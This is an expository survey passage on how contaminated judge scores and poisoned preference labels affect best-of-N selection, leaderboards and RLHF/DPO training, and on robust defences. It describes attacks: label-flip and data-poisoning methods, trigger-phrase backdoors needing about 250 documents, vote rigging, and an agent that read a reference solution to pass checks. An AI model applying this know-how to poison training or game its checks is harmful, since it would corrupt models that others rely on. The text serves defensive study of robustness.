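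If both judges added the same amount, no weights could remove it, so CARE can correct only a bias that affects judges unequally. It also goes wrong if the strongest common factor is not quality, which Zhao and colleagues suggest checking with a small set of human ratings. None of its guarantees cover an adversary. Hostile judges that coordinate their scores create a strong common factor, and weights that cancel a bias can magnify a false score. In the example with two judges, every false point from the first judge moves the result by two.

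## Selecting one candidate out of many

Pipelines often use best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes many answers to one prompt and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score. This improves a model's answers without retraining, but it tolerates far less contamination than comparing two averages, because taking the maximum favours the most inflated score, which averaging would dilute with good ones.

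### How a rare inflated score wins

Suppose a fraction p of answers carries a false score higher than any honest one. A corrupted answer then wins whenever the pool contains at least one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Candidates (N) | Corrupted winner at p = 0.1% | Corrupted winner at p = 1% | Largest p that keeps the risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 14.9% | 0.32% |
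| 64 | 6.2% | 47.4% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 0.05% |

In the running example, a comparison of two means withstood hostile judges until they made up 9.1% of the panel. If 9.1% of candidates had inflated scores, best-of-64 would return a corrupted answer 99.8% of the time. Much of this difference arises because the first 9.1% is a share of judges and the second is a share of candidates. A hostile judge's score is averaged with honest scores for the same answer, but when an answer's only score is inflated, no honest score offsets it.

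Scores that are too low do little harm. If parser failures turn 3% of scores into zeros, the pipeline misses the best answer 3% of the time and usually selects the second-best instead.

A bounded scale helps if honest answers also reach the top score. If 4% of answers earn an honest 10, 1% get a false 10, and the pipeline breaks ties at random, then one in five of the tens is false, so a corrupted answer wins at most 20% of the time, however large the pool.

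Scoring each answer with a panel of judges also helps, provided the judges fail independently. If each judge has a 10% chance of inflating any given answer and the panel uses the median score, the chance that a corrupted answer wins best-of-64 selection is 84% with three judges, 42% with five and 5.5% with nine. But if 1% of answers contain text that fools every judge, that chance is at least 47% however large the panel is.

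As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, best-of-N can only return answers that the base model already produces, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. The paper also cites a limit on how far selection can shift the model's behaviour. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the limit is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for N = 64. Even within this limit, selection at N = 64 makes a sufficiently rare exploit almost 64 times as likely.

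### When more candidates make the answer worse

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula that also covers ordinary scoring errors. They rank all possible answers to a prompt by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The winner's expected quality is

∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

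At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of ranks nearly half the time. If true quality lies between 0 and 10, a defect confined to those ranks can therefore lower the winner's expected quality by up to 4.7 points but change the average over all answers by at most 0.1. Developers usually grade reward models by their accuracy across many ordinary pairs of answers, which could easily miss such a defect.

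Gui and colleagues prove that adding candidates can hurt only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring answers there are worse on average. Whether this happens among the highest scores depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors, since an extreme score can come from either an excellent answer or a large error. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, large ones are so rare that a higher score always indicates a better answer. If large errors are more common, as in heavy-tailed distributions, the highest scores eventually carry almost no information about quality, and the winner is no better than a random pick. If the scorer is least consistent on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random pick, because bad answers produce the most extreme scores.

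They also tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the answers scored in the top eighth were at least as good as average. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. There, correctness with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two candidates and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. For three other models, any selection was worse than a random pick, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

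The proposed remedy is to cap N. Operators use half of their labelled prompts to find the N at which correctness peaks and the other half to check that stopping there helps. In the six bad combinations, the cap raised correctness by about 9 points compared with N = 32. This test cannot show that larger pools are safe, because a defect in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

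Other results also vary with the scorer and the task. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy and performance fell once N exceeded 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as common for performance to rise and then fall as N grows, and cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

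*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found a much smaller problem in agents that act over many steps. A selector model chose among candidate actions at each step, and a judge then looked for attempts that had passed the final check by cheating. The judge flagged only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, with no significant increase under selection. In one attempt the paper describes, the selector repeatedly chose actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. The low total is reassuring about ordinary use, but the experiment included no exploits planted for the selector to find.

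### Collecting several scores for each candidate

With several scores per candidate, a pipeline can look for the candidate with the best typical score instead of the best single score. Statisticians call doing this with as few scores as possible best-arm identification, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In Altschuler and colleagues' contaminated version, each new score is corrupted with probability ε regardless of the candidate, so most of each candidate's scores are uncorrupted.

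They consider three adversaries. The weakest, the oblivious adversary, commits to its false scores in advance. The strongest, the malicious adversary, can influence which scores it replaces. Between these two they add a prescient adversary, which chooses its false scores after seeing every honest score, including future ones, but cannot influence which scores it replaces.

Against all three adversaries, the error of a candidate's sample median consists of an unavoidable bias and a sampling error that shrinks as scores accumulate, just as in a two-way comparison. The bias is the same for the oblivious and prescient adversaries, because the most damaging thing either can do to a median is send extreme scores, which takes no foresight. A malicious adversary can roughly double the bias.

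If two candidates are closer than the sum of their biases, no amount of data can reliably order them. The table applies this to candidates one point apart whose honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

| Contamination (ε) | Adversary | Closest candidates that can be ordered | Scores needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Oblivious or prescient | 0.26 points apart | about 1.8 times |
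| 5% | Malicious | 0.50 | about 4 times |
| 10% | Oblivious or prescient | 0.56 | about 5 times |
| 10% | Malicious | 1.01 | impossible |

This limit matters more in large pools. If the quality of 100 candidates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best leads the second-best by only 0.36 points on average. At 10% contamination, even an oblivious adversary can usually hide which of the two is better. With enough scores, though, the candidate with the highest median is at most about 0.56 points worse than the best one.

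Altschuler and colleagues adapt a standard algorithm, successive elimination, with few changes:

1. Collect an initial batch of scores for every candidate.
2. Discard any candidate whose median trails the leader's by more than twice the current allowance for sampling error.
3. Collect more scores for the survivors, reduce the allowance, and repeat until one candidate remains.

The main addition is the initial batch of scores, needed because the median's guarantee holds only above a minimum number of scores, which depends on an upper limit for ε. If the proof relies on the honest scores between the 25th and 75th percentiles, a 95% guarantee at 10% contamination takes about 195 scores for a single candidate, or 364 against a malicious adversary. After that, the number of further scores each rival needs grows with the inverse square of its effective gap from the best candidate, as in a two-way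 comparison. Clearly worse candidates therefore drop out after few further scores, and most of the scores go to close rivals. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the leaders are too close to rank, the operator has to stop early and accept any of them.

Some algorithms that are faster on clean data do not work on contaminated data. They can discard the best candidate as long as a close rival survives, and they rely on these small losses adding up to a small total. For example, if three candidates are worth 7, 6.5 and 6, an adversary with 10% contamination can make the first look equal to the second and the second look equal to the third. An algorithm that replaces the first with the second and then the second with the third loses a full point, even though comparing the first and third directly would have shown the difference.

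*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ranks candidates by their means instead of their medians, using a trimmed mean to limit the effect of bad scores. Ranking by mean can change the winner. If 90% of honest judges give an answer an 8 and the other 10% notice a serious error and give it a 0, its median is 8 but its mean is 7.2. An answer that every honest judge scores 7.5 would then win only if candidates are ranked by mean. The mean-based method also covers pass/fail verdicts, which the median method's assumptions exclude.

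In exchange, the bias is somewhat larger, of order σε√ln(1/ε) instead of σε, and the guarantee covers only oblivious adversaries. The bound on the number of scores is also at least 8K/ε² × ln(1/δ) for K candidates and a failure probability of δ. At 95% confidence, that is about 2,400 scores per candidate for ε = 10% and 240,000 for ε = 1%. The bound grows as contamination becomes rarer because the method trims a smaller share of the scores and needs more data to trim it accurately. Since ε only has to be an upper limit, an operator can lower the bound by assuming a higher contamination rate and accepting a larger bias.

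The guarantee also has a flaw as stated, because the method trims only a share ε/2 of the scores from each end. If 10% of scores are bad and all of them are too high, half of the bad scores survive the trimming. On an unbounded scale, an adversary could use them to move the mean by any amount. Trimming slightly more than ε from each end would fix this.

In simulations with four candidates and normal scores, the median version of successive elimination needed slightly fewer scores than the trimmed-mean version. Another algorithm by Mukherjee and colleagues beat both, including on ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions, but it used narrower error margins than their theory supports. With the proven margins, it did worse than their own version of successive elimination.

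### Public leaderboards

Ranking models on a leaderboard is also a way to select from many candidates. Huang and colleagues, who showed that removing a few votes can change the top of Chatbot Arena, ran the same test on several leaderboards. To test a top five or top ten, they compared models inside the group with models outside it, starting with the closest pair.

| Leaderboard | Raters | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
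|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Neither vote compared the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. The leaderboard fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together, so an unexpected loss to a weak opponent can keep a strong model out of first place. In a separate test, removing three votes swapped the fifth- and sixth-placed models, changing which models were in the top five.

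Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. It also ranks only six models, and the leader of a small group tends to be further ahead. Rankings based on human judgments were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on AI judgments. In the same test on professional basketball results, only 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team, so the fragility is not unique to language models.

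These figures describe the worst possible choice of votes, and careless voting does much less damage per vote. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Deliberate voting is closer to the worst case. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which hundreds of new votes raised a model's rank despite about 1.7 million existing votes.

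### Choosing at random from the top

A simple remedy is to pick at random from the top fraction q of candidates instead of always taking the top scorer. If a fraction p of candidates is corrupt, they make up at most p/q of the top group, even if all of them reach it. With p at 1% and q at 10%, the chance of a corrupted pick is at most 10%, compared with 63.4% for the top scorer of 100. The bound holds however high the false scores are, and the method does not require identifying the corrupt candidates.

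The drawback is that the pipeline usually doesn't select the best answer. The table assumes 100 candidates, of which 1% are corrupted on average. Honest answers have scores equal to their true quality, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Corrupted answers have a true quality of 2.

| Pick from | Chance of a corrupted pick | Average quality if no candidate is corrupt | Average quality at 1% corruption |
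|---|---|---|---|
| The top scorer | 63.4% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| The top 5 | 20% | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| The top 10 | 10% | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| The top 25 | 4% | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| All 100 | 1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Taking the top scorer beats picking from the top 10 only if fewer than about 0.14% of candidates are corrupt. If a trusted evaluator is available, having it choose among the top 10 can do better. This takes ten trusted evaluations instead of 100 and usually recovers the best honest answer.

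The idea comes from Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, which Everitt and colleagues later applied to corrupted rewards. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the general result. If each action has some hidden cost, picking at random from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of picking at random from all of them. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains this with a lemma showing that a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

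The guarantee therefore depends on the base distribution. If an adversary can add many of its own candidates to the pool, p rises, and once p reaches q the bound allows every pick to be corrupt. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Over two successive choices from the top 10%, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey also proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only when there is a limit on how far scores can underestimate true performance. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and video games in which the wrong behaviour could earn a high score, such as trapping a pinball between bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the score in all three. They did clearly better than imitating human play, which corresponds to picking from all candidates, in only one game, and only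 when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, the only one the guarantee covered. These quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the theorem's rule. A pipeline that draws directly from a scored pool avoids that source of error.

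## Training on corrupted preferences

A false score in best-of-N selection affects only which answer is picked from one pool, but training a model on false preference labels can change its behaviour on prompts that no rater saw. The damage depends on how the false labels arise and how many uncorrupted labels address the same question.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B in 70% of comparisons. Flipping 20% of the labels at random still leaves A preferred in 62%, and random flips cannot reverse the order at any rate below 50%. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can produce a tie by changing 20% of all comparisons from A to B.

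Random flips weaken what the model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, flips that lower A's share of the labels from 70% to 62% reduce its reward lead over B from 0.85 to 0.49. DPO's β setting controls how far a given reward lead moves the policy from its starting point. When training converges, it has multiplied the odds of A over B by e^(lead/β). At β = 0.1, the value Fujisawa and colleagues use, random flips reduce that factor from about 4,800 to about 130. A still ranks above B, but the order is less secure for pairs with smaller leads or fewer labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% rise in the rate of flipped labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%.

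### Why data coverage matters

Preference datasets rarely compare the same two answers many times, so the model has to generalise from one pair to another. Most of the theory simplifies this by describing each answer with d known features and treating its reward as a weighted sum of them. Zhou and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO then both reduce to logistic regression, where the label on a pair depends on the difference between the two answers' features and training estimates the weights. Their adversary can read the whole dataset and change up to a fraction ε of the labels, but not the answers.

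The damage depends on coverage, meaning how well the pairs in the dataset represent the differences that matter to the policy. Suppose that citing sources is worth one unit of reward, so that an answer with citations beats an otherwise identical answer without them 73% of the time. If a quarter of all pairs differ in whether they cite sources, an adversary who controls 1% of all labels can flip at most 4% of the labels on those pairs. The answer with citations then wins 69% of the time, and the estimated value of citing falls from 1 to about 0.8. An adversary who controls 2% of the labels does about twice as much damage. If only 1% of pairs differ in citations, an adversary with 1% of the labels can control all the labels on those pairs and teach the model anything about citing.

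Uniform coverage rules out the second case. It requires the average squared difference between paired answers to be at least some ξ for every feature and every weighted combination of features. Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy's loss, its shortfall in expected reward against the best policy, is then at most of the order of

e^B × (ε + 1/√n) / ξ,

where n is the number of pairs and B limits the size of the weights and so of the rewards. More data shrinks the 1/√n term but leaves the ε term unchanged.

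Weaker coverage requires only that the dataset represent the differences between one good policy and a reference policy. A number κ measures how much larger those differences are than the ones in the dataset, in the worst direction. The bound becomes

e^B × √(dκ) × (√ε + √(d/n)).

The ε and √ε rates both come from a balance between false labels, which pull the weights away from the truth, and honest labels, which pull them back. The honest pull grows with the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences over all pairs. The false pull grows with ε times the size of the error on the corrupted pairs. Under uniform coverage, any error in the weights shows up across the dataset, so the honest labels counteract it, and the two pulls balance at an error of about ε/ξ. Without uniform coverage, the error can be confined to the corrupted pairs, where honest labels on other subjects do not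 counteract it. For example, an error of 1 on 1% of the pairs is a root-mean-square error of only 0.1 over the whole dataset.

An error that looks small on average can still reduce reward substantially. Suppose again that only 1% of pairs differ in their citations, and that an adversary makes those labels favour neither answer. On all other prompts, suppose a brief citation would add 0.1 to the reward, although no pair in the dataset tests this. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to cite, and it loses 0.1 of reward on nearly every prompt, which is the square root of 1%. Coverage is still good by the weaker measure, because the average squared difference is 0.01 both in the dataset and in the answers the model could have given.

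Some loss is provably unavoidable. For offline reinforcement learning with d features, where the learner sees rewards instead of preferences, Zhou and colleagues cite a lower bound proportional to dε. Intuitively, if d topics are equally common, an adversary can use all εn of its corrupted labels on one topic and corrupt a share dε of that topic's labels. The upper bound for uniform coverage matches this lower bound, apart from the e^B factor, when coverage is as good as possible (ξ = 1/d). For weaker coverage, Zhou and colleagues leave open whether √ε is necessary, since the lower bound they know of is only proportional to ε. The citation example suggests that √ε is necessary, at least for their measure of coverage, because the adversary could produce identical labels if citations were harmful, and no algorithm could then tell which policy to choose.

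Both bounds are loose in practice. With 100 features, ξ is at most 0.01, so even under the best coverage a contamination rate of 1% gives ε/ξ = 1 before the other factors. But the e^B factor reflects a real weakness, because when raters almost always agree, the few dissenting labels determine the size of the estimated reward lead. If A beats B 99.3% of the time, its lead is 5, and switching 1% of all comparisons from A to B reduces the estimate by about 0.9. If A and B were evenly matched, the same change would move the estimate by only 0.04.

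RLHF can work with weaker coverage than DPO. Zhou and colleagues analyse a cautious version of RLHF that considers all the weights consistent with the data and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. This version avoids answers about which the data provide little information, so the dataset needs to cover only the good policy and the reference. DPO does not track uncertainty, and its bound requires coverage of every policy it might learn. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that standard DPO cannot avoid this requirement.

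The same rates hold when several agents learn together from preferences. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let the adversary replace whole records, including the behaviour that raters compared. They obtain a loss close to order ε under uniform coverage and √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it.

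### How many labels it takes to force a policy

The bounds above limit the damage from a given fraction of false labels. The reverse question is how many false labels an attacker needs to make training produce a particular policy.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, answer it for DPO under the same simplified model. Training stops where the pulls of all the pairs cancel out. They prove that flipping a label changes the total pull by a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever state the model is in. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, one flip can change the total by at most 2β. To make training stop at a target policy, the flips must cancel the pull g that the honest data would exert there. The attacker therefore needs at least

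‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the strength of that pull.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons of A and B, with 700 wins for A, and the attacker wants to keep the model indifferent between them, as it was at the start. At indifference, each label has half its maximum effect. B's 300 wins cancel 300 of A's, and the remaining 400 have the combined effect of 200 labels at full strength. If the two answers are as different as the features allow, the lower bound is therefore 200 flips. Flipping 200 labels, the same 20% that produced a tie in the simple count, is also enough.

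The bound grows with the number of honest pairs that oppose the target, because each adds to g. With 2,000 comparisons split in the same way, the attacker would need 400 flips. If 9,000 pairs on unrelated features were added to the original 1,000, 200 flips would still be enough, because the added pairs have no effect on this question. Those flips would make up only 2% of the dataset.

Yang and colleagues also give certificates that no attack with K flips can reach a target. These depend on whether the flips shift the model in the same direction. If every available pair had the same feature difference, K flips would have K times the effect of one. If the differences were all at right angles, K flips would have only √K times the effect, so an attacker who needed 100 times the effect of one flip would have to make 10,000. For a given amount of honest data opposing the attack, it is therefore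 easier to steer the model on a point that many pairs test. Failing a certificate does not prove that an attack exists, and deciding whether one exists is computationally intractable in general.

An attacker who can add new pairs has more freedom than one who can only flip labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume that this attacker can write pairs with any feature difference. They prove that, for both RLHF and DPO, adding a number of pairs roughly proportional to the size of the clean dataset is enough to force a target policy. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker needs this many pairs, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way.

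The matching lower bound, which covers DPO, is much weaker. Apart from rounding, the attacker needs at least

3.6 × λ × D² − n

pairs, where n is the number of clean pairs. D is the distance between the target's parameters and the starting model's, less a tolerance, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 1 and D = 10, the bound is about 360 − n, so it gives no protection once the dataset has 360 clean pairs. Subtracting n in effect allows for the possibility that every clean pair already supports the target. The bound is informative mainly when there are few or no clean pairs, and for an empty dataset Nika and colleagues prove a nearly matching upper bound.

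### Correcting for a known flip rate

Changing the loss function can make training less sensitive to false labels. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO (rDPO), an early method with a guarantee. It assumes that every label flips at random with the same known probability c, and it corrects the loss so that its average equals the average loss on clean labels. In the running example, the correction turns the recorded 62% back into 70%.

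Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the policy's loss shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels, so halving the loss could take 16 times as many labels. Zhou and colleagues improved the rate to n^(−1/2), which lowers that factor to four. Both results assume that labels are flipped at random. When an adversary chooses the labels, Zhou and colleagues' guarantee for the same method includes an error that more data does not remove. For a single pair, the correction cannot change which answer leads, because it maps a recorded share of 50% to 50%, so the adversary who produced a tie with 20% of the labels would still produce one.

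Tests of rDPO have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT2-large, a small model from 2019, on a synthetic dataset of 1,697 pairs about financial choices, and rDPO beat ordinary DPO when labels were flipped at random. Fujisawa and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on conversations after flipping 40% of the labels, and rDPO did slightly worse than DPO. Ministral-8B, for example, won 57.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 after training with rDPO and 58.0% after training with DPO. The size of the correction may explain this. DPO gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how unlikely the label is under the model. Correcting for a flip rate c adds c/(1 − 2c) to every weight, which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% but 2 at 40%. At 40%, the additions to unflipped labels (60% × 2 = 1.2) exceed those to flipped labels (40% × 2 = 0.8) by only 0.4. That difference corrects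 the bias, but the large opposing additions also introduce a lot of noise.

### Ignoring labels the model finds implausible

Under ordinary DPO, a label has the most influence when the model gives it a probability near zero. Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO to give such labels little influence. It multiplies each label's influence by p^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label and γ is a setting with a default of 2, so the influence approaches zero as p does. Statisticians call this property redescending, and Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, rDPO and three other variants lack it.

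Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the answers' lengths, the predictability of their text, and the gap between the model's ratings of them. When the flip estimate is fixed above zero, the formula also pushes the weight of an implausible label towards zero. The table compares how strongly one label influences training under each method. The columns have different scales, so only the pattern within each column matters.

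| Probability the model gives the recorded label | DPO | rDPO (c = 20%) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | FA-DPO (20% flip estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.081 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

Hölder-DPO's guarantee describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination, so it does not bound the loss at a contamination rate of 20%. It also assumes that a model trained on clean data would assign a very low probability to almost every flipped label. This assumption fails when preferences are close. If honest raters prefer A 70% of the time, a false label for B has a probability of 30% under the true model and looks the same as an honest minority vote. An adversary can exploit this by flipping labels on subjects where the model does not strongly favor either answer. If false labels come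 to dominate such a subject, the honest labels will look implausible, and the method will discount them instead.

With 40% of labels flipped at random, Ministral-8B trained with Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons, against 58.0% with ordinary DPO. The larger NeMo-12B won 64.7%, against 60.2%. Hölder-DPO can also clean a dataset for other methods. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs it marked as suspect from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, ordinary DPO trained on the remaining pairs beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. None of these experiments included an adversary who chose which labels to flip.

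FA-DPO lets the probability of a flipped label vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic for tired or confused raters than assuming every label is equally likely to flip. Xu and colleagues prove that if the estimated flip probabilities are accurate, training recovers the solution that clean labels would give. An adversary can make these estimates inaccurate by flipping labels on pairs of typical length and difficulty.

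### Removing the most influential pairs

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) assumes that an adversary flips preference labels and that the operator knows an upper limit, K, on the number of flips. Its method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs on which a flip could have the largest effect and trains on the rest. The operator can identify these pairs without knowing which labels are false, because the effect of a flip depends only on the features of the two answers.

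Up to K flips may survive the trimming, but none can have a larger effect than the most influential remaining pair. Suppose an adversary can flip 100 labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have a possible effect of 2 and the rest 0.2. In ordinary DPO, the adversary can shift the average pull by up to 100 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.02. After the 100 most influential pairs are trimmed, surviving flips can shift it by at most 100 × 0.2 / 9,900, or about 0.002.

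Trimming also deletes honest information, and the guarantee includes a separate term for the resulting bias. Yang and colleagues prove that no attack with at most K flips can move the trained parameters more than a fixed distance from those that clean data would have produced. The proof assumes the simplified feature model and requires training to stay within a limited region around its starting point. But the bound their explicit formula gives on the shift in the average pull is never smaller than ordinary DPO's worst case. In the example, the formula allows up to 0.022 for the deleted information, which brings the total to 0.024, compared with 0.02 for ordinary DPO. Trim-K has the better guarantee only if the deleted pairs would have affected training in roughly the same way as the pairs it keeps.

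The main experiments used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was a simple model built on fixed text features rather than a full language model. Yang and colleagues measured each trained policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case for the method, since Trim-K deletes exactly the pairs the attacker chose. A variant that gives those pairs less weight instead of deleting them reduced it to 0.064.

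The benefit was much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular policy. Trim-K with a penalty for moving away from the starting model reached 0.1176, while ordinary DPO with the same penalty reached 0.1296. On three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat DPO when 20–30% of labels were false, but at lower rates the bias from the defence could outweigh the effect of the attack. The guarantee is lost if K is set too low, and good data is discarded if it is set too high.

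### Whether the fraction or the count matters

The theoretical limits are fractions, but in two sets of experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) mixed false feedback from an ordinary user into a standard preference dataset. They trained Zephyr-7B mainly with KTO, a method that learns from upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs of responses. About 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. With 100 among 10,000 clean examples, the model chose false financial news over a correct statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% with none.

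The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. In the tests on false news and fictional entities, even 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 left its open-ended answers unchanged. In a preliminary run in which half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was easier to induce, and appeared in 60% of solutions when 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues report far lower figures for DPO than for KTO, although they describe the effects as comparable. With 200 poisoned examples in the tests on fictional entities, the false claim appeared in about 11% of forced choices under DPO and up to 65% under KTO.

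In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in pre-training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar planted behaviour in one of their pre-training experiments.

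These results do not contradict the theory, which measures contamination relative to the honest data on the same question. The table applies the running example to a dataset of a million pairs. On each topic, honest raters prefer the better answer 70% of the time, and an attacker wants the two answers to tie. For simplicity, we assume that labels on one topic do not affect the others.

| Topic's share of the dataset | Honest pairs on the topic | Flips needed for a tie | Share of the whole dataset |
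|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2 | 0.0002% |

In every row, the attacker must flip 20% of the topic's labels, but these can be a tiny share of the whole dataset. An attacker who adds labels instead of flipping them needs twice as many, or 200 for a topic with 500 honest pairs. Expanding the dataset raises these counts only if some of the new pairs concern the attacked topic. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, that most clean feedback is unrelated to the false claim and so does little to cancel it.

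A trigger phrase is the extreme case because no honest example contains it. With no honest examples to contradict theirs, the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour. The closest theoretical parallel is Nika and colleagues' result for an empty dataset, where the number of pairs needed depends on how far the target is from the starting model and on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but not on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this up to 13 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, which is small by current standards.

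The fraction of false labels does matter on topics that many honest raters address, because the number of false labels needed to overturn the honest preference grows in proportion to the number of honest labels. If a pipeline has 500 honest pairs on a sensitive subject, collecting 4,500 more would multiply the number of false labels needed by ten. A million more pairs on other subjects would add little protection.

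## Using ratings from people who want to steer the result

Some raters misreport their opinions without being careless or hostile. A user who sincerely wants a more cautious assistant may overstate that preference if this moves the model further. If every user does this, the pipeline has no honest majority to rely on, so it matters whether raters can benefit from misreporting under its rule for combining ratings. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

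### When exaggeration pays

Suppose three users rate how cautious a model should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 3, 5 and 8, and each prefers a result closer to their own number. If the pipeline takes the mean, honest reports give 5.3. The third user can raise that to 6 by reporting 10, and the first can then pull it back to 5 by reporting 0. If the scale had no limits and the other two reported honestly, the third user could get 8 by reporting 16.

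If the pipeline takes the median, honest reports give 5. The third user can't raise it, because any report above 5 leaves the median unchanged and any report below 5 lowers it. Likewise, the first user can't lower it, so none of the three can do better than reporting honestly. This property is separate from the median's high breakdown point, which limits the damage from false reports but not the incentive to make them.

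With an even number of raters, the median is usually the average of the two middle ratings, and a rater can then gain by lying. If two users want 3 and 8, the median is 5.5, but the first can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe a remedy that Hervé Moulin proposed in 1980, adding a fictitious voter. If that voter's rating is fixed at 5, the median becomes 5 and neither user can gain by lying.

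When raters score several qualities at once, they can gain by lying under the geometric median. Every rater pulls on the result with equal force, but a rater can redirect that pull towards a quality on which the result moves more easily. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simplest example, honesty leaves the result up to 1.15 times as far from the rater's target as the best lie would, and they prove that this factor has no upper limit in other cases. With many raters drawn from one smooth distribution, the factor has a limit that depends on how polarised the raters are. The best lie tends to move towards the quality that divides people most, so if many raters lie, the result could reflect only that quality.

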